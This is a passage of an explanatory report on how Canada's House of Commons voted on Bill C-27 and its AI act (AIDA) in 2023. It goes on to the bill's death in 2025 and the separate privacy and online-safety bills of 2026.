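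Masse was right about the Speaker's powers. On 1 June 2026, a later Speaker stated the same limit in a ruling on Bill C-31, a budget bill, without citing the C-27 decision. A member had asked for a separate vote on new rules for air travel complaints, and for the transport committee to study them. The Speaker granted the vote but said House rules did not authorize the Chair to send parts of a bill to different committees, according to openparliament.ca.

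The House itself can have a bill divided, as Regan had explained in 2017, so Masse was not quite right that only the government could act. In this House, the opposition parties together outnumbered the Liberals. Once Bill C-27 was in committee, opposition members tried to have the House divide it. Williams tried in June 2023, and in December 2024 Masse moved to let the committee divide the bill in two, according to openparliament.ca (2024).

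## The two votes of 24 April 2023 and what followed from them

The House voted on Bill C-27 on Monday 24 April 2023, four days after the debate ended. It approved the privacy parts by 205 votes to 109 and AIDA by 203 to 112.

The two votes are easy to mix up because both usually appear under the same title, the second reading of Bill C-27. *Journals No. 183* (2023), the House of Commons' official record of decisions, shows that vote 300 was on "Parts 1 and 2, including the schedule to clause 2", and vote 301 was on part 3, AIDA.

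### How the parties voted

The Journals list members by name, without their parties. Sorted by party, the names come out like this:

| | Privacy parts, yes | Privacy parts, no | AIDA, yes | AIDA, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 148 | 0 | 147 | 0 |
| Conservative | 0 | 109 | 0 | 111 |
| Bloc Québécois | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| NDP | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
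| Total | 205 | 109 | 203 | 112 |

The Speaker had allowed members to vote on AIDA separately from the rest of the bill, but 311 of the 312 who took part in both votes voted the same way each time. The exception was Kevin Vuong, an independent, who voted for the privacy parts and against AIDA.

AIDA's majority was slightly smaller mostly because attendance differed between the two votes. Two Liberals, Parm Bains and Arielle Kayabaga, voted only on the privacy parts. The Liberal Hedy Fry and the Conservatives Pierre Paul-Hus and Karen Vecchio voted only on AIDA, according to the party lists in openparliament.ca's *2nd reading of Bill C-27*.

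Eight members had paired for both votes, four of them Liberals, three from the Bloc and one a Conservative. In a pair, two members from opposite sides agree to abstain so that their absences cancel out, according to the House of Commons' *Vote No. 301* (2023). Francesco Sorbara, who had given the fullest Liberal account of AIDA, was paired and so did not vote on it.

### Whether the opposition could have removed AIDA

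The Conservatives, the Bloc and the NDP could have removed AIDA from the bill that day. If the 28 Bloc members and 24 New Democrats who voted yes had voted no, AIDA would have lost by 164 to 151. Four Liberals other than the Speaker missed the vote without pairing, but their votes would not have changed that result.

But both the Bloc and the NDP would have had to vote no to defeat AIDA. At least 46 of the members who voted yes would have had to switch, and neither party had that many. If only the Bloc had switched, AIDA would have passed by 175 to 140, and if only the NDP had, by 179 to 136. If both parties had abstained, it would still have passed, by 151 to 112.

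(The same three parties could also have defeated the privacy parts, by 161 to 153.)

If the House had defeated only part 3, a privacy bill would have gone to committee by itself, which was half of what René Villemure of the Bloc had proposed on the first day of debate. The other half, a redrafted AI bill, would have depended on the government. The Liberals might have introduced one, since they had presented AIDA as urgent, but defeating part 3 would not have required them to.

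### Why the Bloc and the NDP voted yes

Villemure had criticized AIDA as unfinished but still promised the Bloc's support at second reading. His colleagues' speeches help explain why. Luc Desilets had welcomed the act as a step forward, and Jean-Denis Garon had objected to keeping the bill out of committee. Both preferred a weak AI law that members could amend to having none to work on.

The NDP's reasons are less clear. Its agreement with the Liberals did not oblige it to support this bill. Brian Masse had asked for a separate vote on AIDA, arguing that members might decide differently about it and the privacy parts, but the NDP voted the same way on both. He had complained partly that the House had never discussed the subject of AIDA, and a committee study would at least begin to fix that. Elizabeth May of the Greens was more explicit that she wanted a long committee study with many AI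 experts, and she voted for both halves of the bill to get it.

This was a reasonable bet, because the committee could still rewrite every clause. Parties hold committee seats roughly in proportion to their numbers in the House, so the Liberals would need another party's support there too. An opposition party that disliked AIDA's details could expect a real chance to change them.

The Bloc and the NDP gave up leverage on 24 April, when they could have taken AIDA out of the bill by voting no. Once the whole bill was in committee, anyone who wanted to separate the parts had to bring a new motion to the House and get it to a vote. The next divided vote on the bill itself would not come until third reading.

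### Why the Conservatives voted no

Conservative members had disagreed about AIDA. Rick Perkins and Michelle Rempel Garner wanted it scrapped, while Cathay Wagantall had offered to work on the bill in committee if the Liberals agreed to split it, which they never did.

The Conservatives had separate objections to the privacy parts, so none of this explains the vote on them. Stephanie Kusie, who spoke on 20 April just before Rempel Garner, was pessimistic about the whole project. After a speech that reviewed the results of the government's 2019 digital charter, she said in an answer recorded on openparliament.ca that she was "not very encouraged" that the bill would protect anyone.

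Perkins had said in November that without a separate vote, AIDA was reason enough to defeat the whole bill. His party got the separate vote and still voted against both AIDA and the privacy parts. This is consistent with Garon's suspicion that the Conservatives wanted to stop the bill whatever its form, but also with their criticism of the privacy parts from the beginning. The votes alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the Conservatives would probably have opposed the privacy reforms even without AIDA.

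### The referral to committee

After the second vote, the Speaker declared part 3 carried and announced that the House had "agreed to the entirety of Bill C-27", according to the record on openparliament.ca. The bill then went to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Because both halves had passed, it did not need reprinting. Part 4, the short part on when the bill would take effect, went to committee with the rest, although neither question had mentioned it.

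The divided vote did not change the bill. James Bezan had suggested that the ethics and public safety committees handle some of the study, but neither had a formal role in it.

### The attempts to split the bill

The Conservatives tried to undo this less than eight weeks later. The House debated Ryan Williams's motion to split Bill C-27 into a privacy bill and an AI bill on 15 June 2023, and again on 30 November. According to the summary of the second debate by openparliament.ca (2023), Conservatives said that AIDA was weak and outdated, that the government had not consulted enough, and that keeping AIDA in the bill could delay privacy changes that Canada needed.

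Villemure had made the last argument a year earlier. It was a good one, but awkward coming from a party that had voted against the same privacy changes in April. Liberals accused the Conservatives of obstruction that day, with some justification, since the debate on splitting the bill also strayed into housing and competition between banks. That did not make the motion wrong. The bill was not split.

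Masse made the next attempt on 10 December 2024, when he moved to let the committee divide the bill into Bills C-27A and C-27B. Villemure had suggested a similar split, with similar names, in November 2022. Masse's motion did not split the bill either, and the session ended less than four weeks later.

By then each of the three parties had proposed splitting the bill, and together they had enough seats to pass such a motion. But each motion came from a single party, long after the vote in which the three could have got most of what they wanted by all voting no.

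### Champagne's amendments

Between the two debates on the Conservative motion, the government made substantial concessions on AIDA's text. On 28 November 2023, Champagne sent the industry committee a letter with detailed amendments to the act and linked them to comments opposition members had made at second reading.

The main change was to "high-impact system", the term that had caused the most trouble. The amended act would name seven classes of these systems, including those used in hiring, biometric identification and health care, and cabinet could later change the list by regulation. The amendments also added specific duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, clarified which duties applied to which businesses, and strengthened the role of the AI and data commissioner.

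Both sides could claim some credit for this. The Liberals had said that committee was the place to improve the bill, and their minister was now doing that. But the opposition had been right that the government could specify much more in the act itself. A list of classes that cabinet can amend is still flexible, and it would have given the House something definite to vote on in April. The new duties for general-purpose systems also support part of Rempel Garner's case. Cabinet could perhaps have covered chatbots under the original text, but the government evidently decided that they needed their own rules.

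The letter did not settle the dispute about splitting the bill. Amendments this large could mean that AIDA had needed a fresh start as a separate bill, as Villemure had said, or that the committee could do the same work without one.

### The end of the bill

Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. The privacy parts died with AIDA, although 205 members had voted for them. Villemure had warned of this outcome, and it is the strongest evidence that the opposition parties were right to want two bills.

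The privacy parts had their own problems, so this is not proof. A separate privacy bill would still have included the tribunal that Conservatives and New Democrats disliked and the "legitimate interest" exception, and members could have spent many months on those. Splitting the bill would have removed one cause of delay and given privacy reform a better chance, though how much better is hard to say.

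### The bills of 2026

The government left out the general AI act when it returned to privacy law. On 15 June 2026 Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36, which would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. As of late August 2026 the House had not begun second reading debate on the bill, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026).

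The new bill has no counterpart to AIDA, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. The law firm's summary also shows that the government gave way on two of the main complaints about the privacy parts of Bill C-27, by leaving out the tribunal and writing a fundamental right to privacy into the law. Gowling WLG counts the bill as the third attempt in six years to replace the federal privacy rules for business.

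The opposition parties had wanted privacy and AI in separate bills. The government has now separated them, but it has not replaced AIDA with the broad AI bill that Villemure and Masse wanted the House to study by itself. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the national AI strategy that Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 4 June 2026 indicated that the government would deal with AI's risks through targeted laws, including the promised privacy reform, instead of a standalone AI law.

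The closest bill to AIDA is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. It covers social media platforms and AI chatbots, and would create a Digital Safety Commission. Chatbot companies would have to act "responsibly", which includes reducing the risk of harmful content and having a protocol for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Bill C-34 is much narrower than AIDA, whose high-impact rules could also have covered hiring software and medical systems.

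The two new bills are linked, because Bill C-36 would bring private-sector privacy under the same commission. The government's 2022 bill covered both privacy and AI but gave them different regulators, whereas the new bills would give privacy and chatbots a single one. The commission would also have the independence that AIDA's critics had asked for and that the minister's own commissioner would have lacked.

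Bill C-34 was apparently still before Parliament on 2 December 2026, when Collins (2026), in *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill*, reported the Privacy Commissioner's view that the bill could operate alongside a Senate bill on young people's access to pornography. In June, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, had welcomed Bill C-34 as "an important first step". He added, in The Canadian Press report, that how well it worked would depend on details the government still had to settle.
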